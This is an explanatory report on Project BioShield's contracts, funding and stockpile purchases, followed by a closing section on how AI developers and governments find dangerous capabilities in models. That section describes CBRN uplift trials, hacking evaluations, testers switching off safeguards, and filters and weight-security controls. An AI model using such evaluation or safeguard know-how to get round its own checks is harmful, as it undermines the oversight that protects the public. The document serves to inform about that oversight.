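Doubling the exposures doubles the order and its cost, although nobody has learned anything new about terrorists. The calculation does not include the probability of an attack. The larger release would probably be harder to carry out, so the government might be spending twice as much to prepare for a less likely attack. If the stockpile already holds some of the drug, the next order grows by an even larger factor. In the last row, it is two and a half times as large.

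The larger order may still be right, because planners have to assume an attack of some size, and running out of medicine in a real attack would be terrible. But the second 18,000 courses are useful only if an attack is larger than the original scenario.

The health department also cannot always afford the amount it calculates it needs. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) acknowledges that funding has "never been sufficient" to meet all of PHEMCE's requirements. If the department in this example had money for only 10,000 courses, a larger scenario would increase the official shortage but not the number of courses it bought.

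### What the contracts do for companies

A company developing a countermeasure faces two main risks. The first, which the Congressional Research Service calls market risk, is that the product works but the government declines to buy it or offers too little. The second, development risk, is that the product fails.

BioShield contracts reduce market risk by fixing a quantity and price in advance. The health department can sign one when it reasonably expects the product to qualify for FDA approval within ten years.

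Under the original form of the contract, the government paid only when the company delivered a substantial part of the order, so the contract did not reduce the company's development risk. This protected taxpayers when the health department canceled its first BioShield contract, for an anthrax vaccine, in December 2006, because the company kept only about $2 million of a possible $879 million. But a small company had to find investors willing to pay for years of work that might earn nothing.

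Congress changed the terms that same month. Under the current U.S. Code, the basic rule is still payment on delivery, with two exceptions:

- The department can pay up to 10 percent of the contract in advance if it decides that the project needs the money to succeed. The company must repay this if it fails to perform.
- The contract can provide a further 5 percent for each milestone the company reaches, up to half of the contract's total value. The company keeps these payments even if the product later fails.

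The advance helps a company pay its bills, but the company formally bears the whole loss if the product fails. In practice, a small company with no product may be unable to repay the advance. Milestone payments are designed to shift part of the loss to the government.

Suppose that a drug costs $150 million to develop and has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works, manufacturing the order costs another $100 million. The table compares three arrangements, and in the last one the company reaches five milestones before the drug fails:

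| Arrangement | Company's result if the drug works | Company's result if it fails | Company's average result | Government's payment if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, and the government later offers $300 million | +$50 million | −$150 million | −$70 million | None |
| $500 million contract, paid on delivery | +$250 million | −$150 million | +$10 million | None |
| $500 million contract with milestone payments | +$250 million | −$25 million | +$85 million | $125 million |

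Without a contract, a sensible company that expected the low offer would not start the project. The guaranteed price makes the project barely worthwhile on average, but the company still has a 60 percent chance of losing $150 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. Milestone payments make the project much more attractive to the company, but 60 percent of the time the government pays $125 million and receives no drug.

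Signing contracts early creates another risk for the government, which can take delivery of a product before FDA approves it. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics pointed out that most drugs entering the approval process are never approved, so the stockpile could fill with products that FDA rejects. The law reduces this risk by letting the department pay a lower price for an unapproved product and a supplement if FDA later approves it. Companies must also agree to seek approval, although the Secretary can waive this requirement.

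In some contracts, the department may also make a company its only supplier of a product for a set period, or pay it a fee to keep spare manufacturing capacity in the United States. Exclusivity makes the contract more valuable to the company, but it leaves the government with no other supplier if the price of the next order seems too high.

### Where the money has come from

Congress provided BioShield's first $5.593 billion in advance, for fiscal years 2004 through 2013, so that companies would believe the government's promise to buy their products. But Congress could still take the money back, and it eventually rescinded or transferred about 40 percent.

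The Congressional Research Service put the amount removed at $2.078 billion in December 2012, when it had only a part-year estimate for 2013. The final figure was $2.291 billion, according to its 2014 review:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advanced development of countermeasures through BARDA | $1.825 billion |
| Basic research on biodefense and emerging diseases | $304 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $137 million |
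| Rescinded | $25 million |

About four fifths of this money still went toward developing countermeasures, so Congress had not abandoned the program's aim. It had moved money from buying products to helping companies develop them, which was reasonable if too few products were ready to buy. But a company that already had a promising product could no longer count on the full fund being available to buy it.

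The health department committed the remaining $3.3 billion or so to purchases. About three quarters of that went to anthrax and smallpox.

Since 2014, Congress has funded BioShield one year at a time. The figure for 2014 comes from the Congressional Research Service, the one for 2022 from the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025), and the rest from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026):

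| Fiscal year | BioShield funding |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $255 million |
| 2022 | $780 million |
| 2023 | $820 million |
| 2024 | $825 million |
| 2025 | $825 million |
| 2026 | $850 million |
| 2027 (President's request) | $725 million |

The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, had asked for $1 billion for 2026. The request for 2027 would cut the program by 15 percent but is still meant to cover 17 material threats, by ASPR's count. ASPR's 2024 list has 18 entries, so it may be counting the two forms of anthrax as one threat.

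Yearly funding is less reassuring to a company than money Congress has already provided. A firm that expects to finish a drug in 2032 has to guess what Congress will provide that year, unless it already has a funded contract. The law also now lets the Secretary spend up to half of the authorized amount on advanced research and development rather than purchases.

Medicines expire, so the government must keep buying them to maintain the stockpile. Once FDA approves a product, the health department may stop buying it through BioShield and start paying for it from the stockpile's annual budget. ASPR reports that two products have recently made this switch and up to eleven more could follow by fiscal year 2029, but the stockpile's budget has not kept pace. ASPR warns that the government could lose products that have no commercial market, along with the money it spent developing them.

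ASPR estimates that the stockpile needs $8.2 billion for 2025 through 2029, about twice what it would receive if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. Officials didn't weigh that estimate against other uses of the money, so it is better evidence of what they want than of what Congress should spend. Still, the stockpile needs continuing funding because the government must regularly replace its contents for as long as it wants to be ready.

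### Is BioShield still authorized?

Congress usually authorizes funding for a program in one law and provides the money in another. For the Special Reserve Fund, the U.S. Code authorizes $7.1 billion for fiscal years 2019 through 2028, covering both purchases and BARDA's advanced development work. The statute sets no expiry date for the power to sign BioShield contracts, which is probably what ASPR means when it describes the program's authorization as "Indefinite."

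BioShield is therefore in a better position than some related programs. According to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), core authorities in the country's main preparedness legislation expired in 2023. On November 24, 2026, Trahan and Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill to renew them.

Congress can keep funding a program after its authorization expires. It specifically authorized funding for the Strategic National Stockpile only through 2023, yet gave the stockpile $1 billion for 2026. Uncertainty may be the bigger problem, and it is a serious one for a program that depends on companies making ten-year investments.

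### Did purchases follow the assessments?

In its second 2011 audit, published that October, GAO found that the health department had based its 2007 plan for developing and buying countermeasures primarily on Homeland Security's risk assessments and its own studies. From 2007 through 2010, the department invested about $1.9 billion in developing countermeasures and $2.4 billion in buying them to carry out the plan's priorities.

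This is decent evidence that the assessments influenced which threats the department prepared for. It is weaker evidence about how the department divided the money among them, because a plan can cover every material threat and still allocate most of the money to two threats. It also does not apply to the program's first purchases, which followed priorities officials had set in 2003.

The health department had intended to update the plan every two years but had not done so by 2011. In the meantime, both departments had continued to assess the threats, and the health department had reconsidered which medicines it wanted and how many. Companies could not tell from the published plan whether priorities had changed. They also lacked specific information about how much the government expected to spend on each priority, which they told GAO they needed when deciding whether to invest.

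GAO recommended an updated plan, and the health department published one in 2012. GAO also recommended that the plan include more specific budget priorities. The department prepared a five-year budget in 2014 and showed it to GAO, but refused to publish it, citing national security. GAO closed the budget recommendation as not implemented.

The health department was reasonably concerned that a detailed budget could reveal which threats the country was neglecting. But BioShield was meant to persuade companies to invest, and they can hardly respond to priorities they cannot see. Congress has since required a public version that does not compromise national security. The law calls for a new edition by March 15 each year, but after delivering one in March 2024, ASPR did not deliver the next until July 2026. It has asked Congress to require one only every two years.

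### Emergency use and vouchers

A determination also makes it easier to use a product that FDA has not approved. Under a 2013 law, a determination is sufficient grounds for authorizing such a product, so the Health Secretary no longer has to wait for an emergency or declare that one may be coming.

The Secretary must still conclude that the agent can cause serious or life-threatening disease, that it is reasonable to believe the product may be effective, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. These conditions matter because five of the early BioShield products, including raxibacumab and a smallpox vaccine for people with certain medical conditions, had no FDA approval of any kind when the government acquired them for the stockpile.

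The 2013 law also ended the automatic one-year limit on these authorizations. They now last until the Secretary decides that the circumstances that justified them no longer exist. An authorization based on a determination with no end date could in principle last for decades.

Until 2023, a company that won approval for a product against a material threat could also receive a priority review voucher, which it could use for a different drug or sell. Vouchers from a similar program for rare childhood diseases sell for more than $100 million, according to JD Supra's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. That is several times the value of the smallest BioShield contracts, such as a $22 million contract for a treatment for radioactive contamination.

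Unlike a BioShield contract, a voucher gave a company the same reward whether the government wanted a thousand doses or a million, and it did not depend on Congress funding a purchase. The faster review could also benefit a drug with no connection to the threat. For example, Moderna used a material threat voucher for its vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus, before the vaccine was approved in May 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Speeds Up RSV Shot with 'Material Threat' Super Voucher*.

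Congress does not appear to have restored FDA's power to award material threat vouchers. Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* reports that Congress revived the childhood disease vouchers in February 2026, through September 2029. For now, a company developing a drug against a material threat may still win a BioShield contract, but it probably can't get a voucher.

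## Did the purchases leave the country better protected?

The purchases probably left the country better protected against several of the agents on the list, though nobody can say by how much. The country now has drugs and vaccines that it lacked in 2001, and some of them have helped in natural outbreaks. But the largest early contract delivered nothing, most of a large stock of smallpox vaccine had expired by the time mpox arrived, and the first BioShield money for Ebola came after the worst Ebola epidemic in history.

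### The official totals

ASPR has published several counts of what BioShield has produced, and they don't agree:

| ASPR document | Products supported | Delivered to the stockpile or held for it by the maker | Approved by FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anniversary post, July 2024 | 39 | Not given | 25 |
| Budget request, April 2026 (text) | 39 | 27 | Not given |
| Budget request, April 2026 (performance table) | 39 | 34 | Not given |
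| Program web page, undated | 29 | 23 | 25 |

The differences probably come from what ASPR counts as one product, and over what period. For example, the text of the 2026 budget request counts from 2007, while ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) includes three products that the government bought in 2004 and 2005. FDA had already approved those three, so BioShield paid only to stockpile them. Of the other 36, FDA later approved 22, two were available under different rules, and six were in late-stage development. The post does not account for the remaining six.

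ASPR lists five more products licensed since 2024. Adding them to the 25 would probably overcount, because one is a freeze-dried form of a smallpox vaccine that FDA had already approved, and another is a burn treatment newly licensed for children. The number of products supported did not grow between 2024 and 2025, when the target was 43.

ASPR puts BioShield funding over the first 20 years at more than $12 billion. That figure very likely includes money Congress moved from purchases to development, since purchases through 2013 totaled only about $3.3 billion and Congress then provided less than $1 billion a year. Dividing $12 billion by 25 approved products gives $480 million each, but this is a poor measure of value because much of the money bought doses and other agencies paid for much of the early research.

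The purchases up to December 2012 are easier to follow, because the Congressional Research Service listed each one:

| Threat | Product | Doses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Licensed vaccine (BioThrax) | 28.75 million | $691 million |
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab, an antitoxin | 65,000 | $334 million |
| Anthrax | Anthrax immune globulin, an antitoxin | 10,000 | $144 million |
| Smallpox | MVA vaccine | 20 million | $505 million |
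| Smallpox | ST-246, an antiviral | 1.7 million | $433 million |
| Botulinum toxin | Antitoxin | 200,000 | $476 million |
| Radiological and nuclear agents | Potassium iodide for children | 4.8 million | $18 million |
| Radiological and nuclear agents | Two treatments for internal contamination | 475,000 | $22 million |

The table leaves out the biggest order of all, because the government never received it.

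### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

On November 4, 2004, the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small biotechnology company in California. The contract was worth about $879 million, including security upgrades. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months, and the National Institutes of Health wanted one that needed no more than three. At three doses each, the order would have covered 25 million people.

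GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) found that VaxGen was at least a year from finishing the second round of human trials for its vaccine and was still working on stability tests left over from an earlier contract. But the first 25 million doses were due within two years, a schedule that industry experts told GAO was close to impossible for any company.

The health department and VaxGen also had very different expectations for the vaccine. A department official put the chance of success at 80 to 90 percent when the department signed the contract. A key VaxGen official put it at 10 to 15 percent. Industry experts said that a vaccine at this stage usually had about a 30 percent chance of success and was five to eight years from completion.

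The company's own estimate makes its decision look strange. With a 12.5 percent chance of collecting $877.5 million, its expected revenue was

0.125 × $877.5 million = about $110 million,

and Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* reports that it spent $175 million developing the vaccine. VaxGen told GAO that it had been counting on the government to relax the schedule. That was a reasonable guess, since the department did extend the deadlines by two years in May 2006, but it meant that the company had signed a contract it did not expect to carry out on time.

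The vaccine failed because it was unstable, a serious defect in a product meant to be stored for years. VaxGen never had more than 120 employees and was losing important staff, including its chief scientist. In November 2006 the FDA stopped the next trial from starting because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would remain stable. The health department canceled the contract the following month. According to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006), the cancellation came on the day President Bush signed the law meant to repair BioShield.

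The government had also left it unclear what VaxGen had to deliver. The FDA published its draft guidance on the emergency use of unapproved products seven months after the contract began. The National Institutes of Health had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a license, but it read the new guidance as requiring 85 to 90 percent. VaxGen now needed tests it had not planned or budgeted for.

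The new law created BARDA and allowed milestone payments, which helped companies through the gap between winning a contract and getting paid. Companies had called this gap "the valley of death," according to CIDRAP News' *VaxGen stops work on anthrax vaccine, seeks partner*. Milestone payments would not have made VaxGen's vaccine stable. BARDA's separate development money was probably more useful, because officials could now pay to find out whether a product worked before placing an order like the one for 75 million doses of VaxGen's vaccine.

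Because the government was to pay on delivery, it lost little on this contract, although it had also paid for VaxGen's earlier development work. The greater loss was time, since FDA did not approve a newer anthrax vaccine until July 2023, almost 19 years after the VaxGen order. That vaccine is an improved version of BioThrax, made by the same company, Emergent BioSolutions.

Meanwhile, the government relied on BioThrax. By June 2007 the stockpile held about 10 million doses, and GAO calculated that lots worth $123 million would expire in 2008 and lots worth $106 million in 2009. The armed forces were vaccinating troops with the same product, so the government could have passed the stockpile's older doses to them and bought fresh ones. The health and defense departments had discussed this in 2004 but did not solve the legal and funding problems. Health officials had instead told CDC to keep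 three expired lots for a possible emergency, which FDA's rules did not allow.

### Raxibacumab and approval without patients

The raxibacumab purchases went better. The drug is an antibody that blocks anthrax toxin, which antibiotics cannot do. The government ordered it in 2006 and again in 2009, and stockpiled it before the FDA approved it on December 14, 2012.

FDA could not require the usual clinical trials to show that a treatment works, because inhalational anthrax is too rare and infecting volunteers would be unethical. Under a 2002 regulation called the Animal Rule, FDA can instead approve a drug if scientists understand how it works, it helps animals in a way that matters for people (usually by improving survival), and human volunteers reach blood levels at least as high as those that worked in the animals. The effect normally has to appear in more than one species. Drugs must still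 be tested for safety in people, and more than 300 healthy adults took raxibacumab in those tests.

Researchers exposed rabbits and monkeys to about 200 times the dose of spores that kills half the animals that receive it. Tsai and Morris report that none of the untreated animals survived, while 44 percent of the rabbits and 64 percent of the monkeys given raxibacumab did.

This was good evidence that the drug worked, but doctors would give it along with antibiotics, and antibiotics alone saved nearly all the animals when treatment started early. To see whether raxibacumab added anything, researchers had to wait until 84 hours after exposure, by which time more than half of the rabbits had died. They then divided the survivors into two groups:

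| Treatment | Rabbits treated | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic alone | 37 | 24 (65 percent) |
| Antibiotic and raxibacumab | 39 | 32 (82 percent) |

If the difference is real, raxibacumab saves one more rabbit for about every six such rabbits treated. If the drug added nothing, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. FDA's advisers voted overwhelmingly that the combination would benefit patients. That seems sensible for a drug given to people who would otherwise have a large chance of dying, although the added benefit is still uncertain.

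If health officials hand out antibiotics quickly after an anthrax attack, most people may never need the antitoxin raxibacumab. It matters most for patients who start treatment late, so its value depends on how slow the response is. ASPR says doctors have used anthrax antitoxins against cutaneous anthrax, the much less deadly skin form of the disease. They have not been tested in a large outbreak of the inhaled form.

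### Smallpox products and mpox

The government bought two new smallpox products with BioShield money before 2013. In June 2007 it ordered 20 million doses of MVA vaccine, later sold as Jynneos, from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. The vaccine uses a virus that cannot multiply in human cells, so people with weakened immune systems can take it. In May 2011 the government ordered ST-246, now called tecovirimat, from SIGA Technologies. Neither product had FDA approval when the government ordered it.

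Both purchases were for smallpox, which had already been eradicated. In May 2022, mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, began spreading in the United States, mainly among men who have sex with men. The FDA had approved Jynneos for both smallpox and mpox in 2019, so the country had already paid for a licensed vaccine against an outbreak that hardly anyone had planned for.

But the government had very little of that vaccine ready. Most of the 20 million doses had expired, and the New York Times reported that only about 2,400 usable doses remained in the stockpile in mid-May, enough for 1,200 people. The government owned more than a million finished doses in Denmark, but most came from a filling line that FDA did not clear until late July. It also owned enough bulk vaccine for many millions more doses, but this still had to be put into vials.

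The stockpile had more than 100 million doses of ACAM2000, an older smallpox vaccine that is dangerous to people with weakened immune systems. Officials hardly used it because many of those at risk from mpox had HIV. Although the country had enough smallpox vaccine for a large share of its population, people had to queue for appointments during the first two months of the outbreak.

In August FDA authorized injecting one fifth of the normal Jynneos dose into the skin rather than beneath it, which stretched the supply. Americans had received more than a million doses by early 2023, and later studies estimated that two doses prevented between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of cases. Cases had started falling sharply in August. The vaccine probably contributed, but people had also changed their behavior, and others had become immune through infection.

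The evidence for tecovirimat is much weaker. ASPR's anniversary post says that two smallpox antivirals were "used to curb the mpox outbreak." Doctors gave tecovirimat to thousands of patients, but that doesn't show that it worked, and in 2024 two randomized trials found that it did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo.

The disappointing mpox results matter for smallpox too. FDA had approved tecovirimat in 2018 under the Animal Rule, after it protected monkeys and rabbits from related viruses. The mpox trials were a rare chance to test a drug approved this way in sick people. The drug might still work against smallpox, a far more severe disease, especially if patients take it early. But the trials are a reason to be less confident in the other products that rely on animal data.

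ASPR now lists the freeze-dried version of Jynneos among its recent successes. This version should last longer in storage, which addresses the most damaging problem in 2022, the vaccine's short shelf life.

### Ebola

Homeland Security made nine determinations in September 2006, including one for Ebola, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the West African epidemic began spreading rapidly in 2014, the health department had not yet used BioShield money to buy anything against the virus. The epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000.

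In 2014 there was no approved vaccine or treatment for Ebola. Several candidates, including a vaccine that Canadian government scientists had developed, had protected monkeys, but none had completed the human trials needed for approval. Doctors gave a few patients an experimental antibody mixture called ZMapp, and the supply ran out in August.

BioShield first paid for Ebola products in September 2017, 11 years after the determination, when BARDA committed about $170 million to two vaccines and two treatments. The FDA approved one of the vaccines, Ervebo, in December 2019 and approved an Ebola treatment for the first time in October 2020. ZMapp, one of the treatments bought in 2017, did poorly in a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo. About half of the patients who received it died, compared with about a third of those who received either of the two best treatments.

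The 2006 determination made it legal to buy an Ebola vaccine, but no company had one close enough to approval to sell. Government research money kept some candidates in development before 2014, and the epidemic then brought urgency, funding and patients for trials. The determination seems to have added little in its first eight years. It was more useful afterwards, because BARDA could buy the products without waiting for a new determination, and a company could expect at least one customer after the epidemic ended.

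Ervebo has since protected people in several African outbreaks. In 2025 the stockpile sent it to five states to vaccinate laboratory and hospital staff who might have to handle Ebola. The vaccine works only against the Zaire species of the virus. Marburg virus received its determination at the same time as Ebola, but ASPR's 2027 budget request still describes Marburg vaccines and treatments as in late-stage development.

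### Did preparing for attacks leave the country short of masks?

The main criticism of BioShield is that it kept funding defenses against a short list of attack agents while the country neglected more likely emergencies. COVID-19 is the obvious example. In March 2020, health officials said the stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion respirator masks the country might need in a year of severe pandemic. The government had given out most of the stockpile's respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

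The best evidence that biodefense purchases contributed comes from the stockpile's own budget. The New York Times reported in March 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, nearly half of that budget of roughly $500 million a year had gone to anthrax vaccine from Emergent. The government was already making such purchases in September 2008, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it bought 14.5 million doses of Emergent's vaccine, BioThrax, for $405 million. That money came from CDC's funds, which were separate from the Special Reserve Fund.

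Defenders of the program can reply that Congress created BioShield for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and that the virus behind COVID-19 had no material threat determination until 2020. Pandemic influenza has its own program, which received $308 million in 2026. It would be unfair to blame BioShield for not buying masks. Congress even took $137 million from BioShield in 2009 to prepare for pandemic flu.

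This is a good defense of the Special Reserve Fund but a much weaker defense of the whole system. Once the stockpile's ordinary budget starts paying for an anthrax product that BioShield first bought, every replacement competes with masks for money, even if the original purchase did not. Nobody can be sure that officials would have spent that money on masks, though. Congress might have given the stockpile less if it had no anthrax products to replace.

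Defenders also argue that a vaccine nobody used was not a waste, any more than fire insurance is a waste in a year without a fire. That is right in principle, but the premium still has to be reasonable. The BioThrax doses due to expire in 2008 and 2009 were worth $229 million, or about $115 million a year. With three doses per person after exposure, 10 million doses would cover about 3.3 million people, so the protection cost around

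$115 million ÷ 3.3 million = $35 per person covered each year.

Whether the protection was worth the cost depends on the chance of an attack. But the government could have had the same protection for less if the armed forces had used the older doses, so it wasted the difference whether or not an attack came.

Congress provided a great deal of money to address the shortages once the pandemic had begun. One ASPR office invested more than $18 billion in countermeasures and American manufacturing between 2020 and 2023, but the interest did not last. In 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and a third for products that need extremely cold storage, which freed almost $38 million that year for other priorities. This looks a lot like what happened after 2009, though it may have been sensible if the equipment was old. ASPR does not say what happened to the equipment.

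### A few suppliers

For nearly every early BioShield product, the government had one supplier. Five companies accounted for about 98 percent of the $2.63 billion it had committed by December 2012. They later became even more concentrated, as Emergent bought Cangene, the maker of the botulinum antitoxin and anthrax immune globulin, in 2014 and acquired raxibacumab in 2017. Adding up the original orders for these products and BioThrax gives

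$691 million + $476 million + $144 million + $334 million = $1,645 million,

or 63 percent of the total. Emergent did not receive all of that money, because other companies owned three of the products when the government ordered them. But anyone replacing those products in 2018 would have had to deal with Emergent for every one.

A company that is the government's only supplier can ask for a high price, and a problem at one of its factories could interrupt several products at once. If the government orders less of a product, the company may stop making it. ASPR wrote in 2024 that manufacturers could make only enough to meet the US government's needs, and that orders from other governments and private buyers could help them expand.

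Paying for a second supplier would not have been easy. The VaxGen contract was partly meant to provide an alternative to BioThrax, and its failure left the government more dependent on Emergent. The National Institutes of Health had funded two companies to develop the new vaccine, which GAO considered the right approach because vaccines often fail. The government's mistake was placing the whole BioShield order with one of them before either had finished developing the vaccine.

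### How ready is the country in 2026?

The 25th anniversary of the anthrax letters prompted several conflicting assessments. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) says the country has strengthened its ability to deliver medicines quickly and coordinate a federal response. *I worked on the CDC investigation of the anthrax letters* (Pkhakadze, 2026) quotes a less confident member of that investigation, who agrees that the country has "come a long way" but warns of "recent widening gaps in public health readiness and mitigation." The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls for restoring biodefense capacity at the White House and updating the national strategies.

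*Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026) offers the most useful comparison with 2001. Mauroni worked on weapons of mass destruction at the Pentagon during the attacks. At the time, the CDC had no emergency operations center, the FBI had no real ability to trace a biological agent scientifically, and the Environmental Protection Agency had no procedures for cleaning a contaminated public building. Mauroni concludes that the country may be better prepared now, but that how much is unclear. He also complains that anniversary discussions, including a panel at CSIS's *25 Years Since the Anthrax Attacks*, focus on medicine and neglect police, intelligence and military work.

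A New York Times article called the country still vulnerable, and in November Mauroni dismissed its headline as "click-bait." The article focused on BioWatch, the air-sampling program, and he is right that one outdated detector does not show that everything else has failed. But experts in the article also described the federal response as uncoordinated and underfunded, which a new detector would not fix.

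Some recent changes are worrying. In 2025 the stockpile gave up its "12-hour push packages," preassembled emergency supplies designed to reach any part of the country within that time. ASPR's 2027 budget request would end the $240 million program that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies and cut BARDA's development budget by about $290 million. ASPR wants states to build their own stockpiles. That could work in a rich state with experienced staff, but an attacker could target a state that lacks the money or staff.

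BioShield's record is easiest to measure in products and doses. Use in outbreaks is also measurable, and ASPR counts two vaccines and six treatments that have helped in recent responses, or about a fifth of the 39 products. That count doesn't show how many lives the products saved. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar patients with and without them, as the tecovirimat trials did. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because no one can count the attacks it may have prevented.

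The Congressional Research Service warned in 2012 that it was difficult to determine how much safer BioShield had made the nation. It noted that the products covered only some of the possible threats and only part of the population. More products have arrived since then, but ASPR's performance measures still give little indication of how well protected the country is. The stockpile reports that its inventory records are 99.98 percent accurate across $11.9 billion of supplies, and that it trained 29,354 people in 2025 against a target of 1,500. More than 25,000 of that total were YouTube views of training videos for a type of mobile medical station that the stockpile stopped offering the same year.

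Officials could learn more by timing a realistic exercise. If a city had to get antibiotics to everyone exposed to anthrax within two days but took five, the country would have a serious problem even if the inventory was accurate. The result would also help BARDA decide what to buy, since a slow city needs more antitoxin for patients who start treatment late, while for a fast city BARDA might do better to spend the money on antibiotics.

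## Who decides today that an AI model has dangerous capabilities, and what follows?

As of December 2026, AI developers make most of the findings about what their models can do, using thresholds they wrote themselves. No single official decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States examine some models but cannot block a release. The US government forced one company to withdraw two models in June 2026, and the European Commission can impose extra duties on the developer of a sufficiently powerful model.

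A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards must apply. A capability finding is a judgement that a particular model has reached the threshold, or that this cannot be ruled out. Several of the best-known findings began in the second, weaker form.

| Date | Who acted | Judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
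| May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping with CBRN weapons | General release with stricter safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, as a precaution | General release with extra safeguards |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release | Access for selected organizations only |
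| June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Cited national security, without giving details | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity | Delays and tighter security, then release with limits |
| December 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Its test results supported the "Critical" rating | No legal consequence |

### How a capability evaluation works

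Testers start from a harm, such as a criminal breaking into a company's network, and work out which abilities would make it easier. They then give the model suitable tools and tasks that need those abilities, and count how often it succeeds.

In hacking, the smaller tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a program to find hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has 95 of these, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A more demanding test is the cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole attack, starting from when it first gets access.

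Testers can't let anyone build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use indirect tests. They might ask the model to solve laboratory problems, or have one group of people write a plan with the model's help and another group write one without it, then score the plans. The difference between the groups' scores is called uplift.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what someone could do after getting past them. The result describes what the model can do without them, so the version on sale may be much less dangerous.

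A success in these tests is more informative than a failure. Suppose that a model can complete an attack in 10 percent of attempts, and testers let it try ten times. The chance that it fails every time is

0.9^10 = 0.35,

so about a third of the time the testers would see no sign of the ability. A criminal who could afford 50 attempts would have a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Testers who see ten failures therefore cannot conclude that the model is safe, which is one reason why companies so often say that they cannot rule something out.

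### The precautionary findings of 2025

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The company's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards. The company was less sure about Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as people with only the internet. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required the protections, but applied them anyway. At the same time, it released Claude Sonnet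 4, a smaller model, under the ordinary standard.

The new measures included automatic filters that checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked extended help with CBRN weapons. The filters were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One control limits how quickly data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights.

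This precaution was a fairly small burden, because Anthropic could still sell the model. The main drawbacks were that it required extra computing and that the filters blocked some legitimate questions by mistake. Anthropic also wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Its threshold for "High" capability in biology was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, could do this, but it treated the agent as "High" anyway.

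### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release.

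A company that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is, so an outside check is useful. AISI provided one in April, when it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones," a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network.

But The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in AISI's tests and did slightly better on the expert-level "capture the flag" tasks. AISI saw the hacking ability as a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which other companies were also making. Anthropic could therefore give defenders only limited time by withholding its model.

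The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure. Glasswing partners and some other defenders got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has two main levels in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. It first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of these conditions:

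- Without human help, it can find flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on well-protected targets.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

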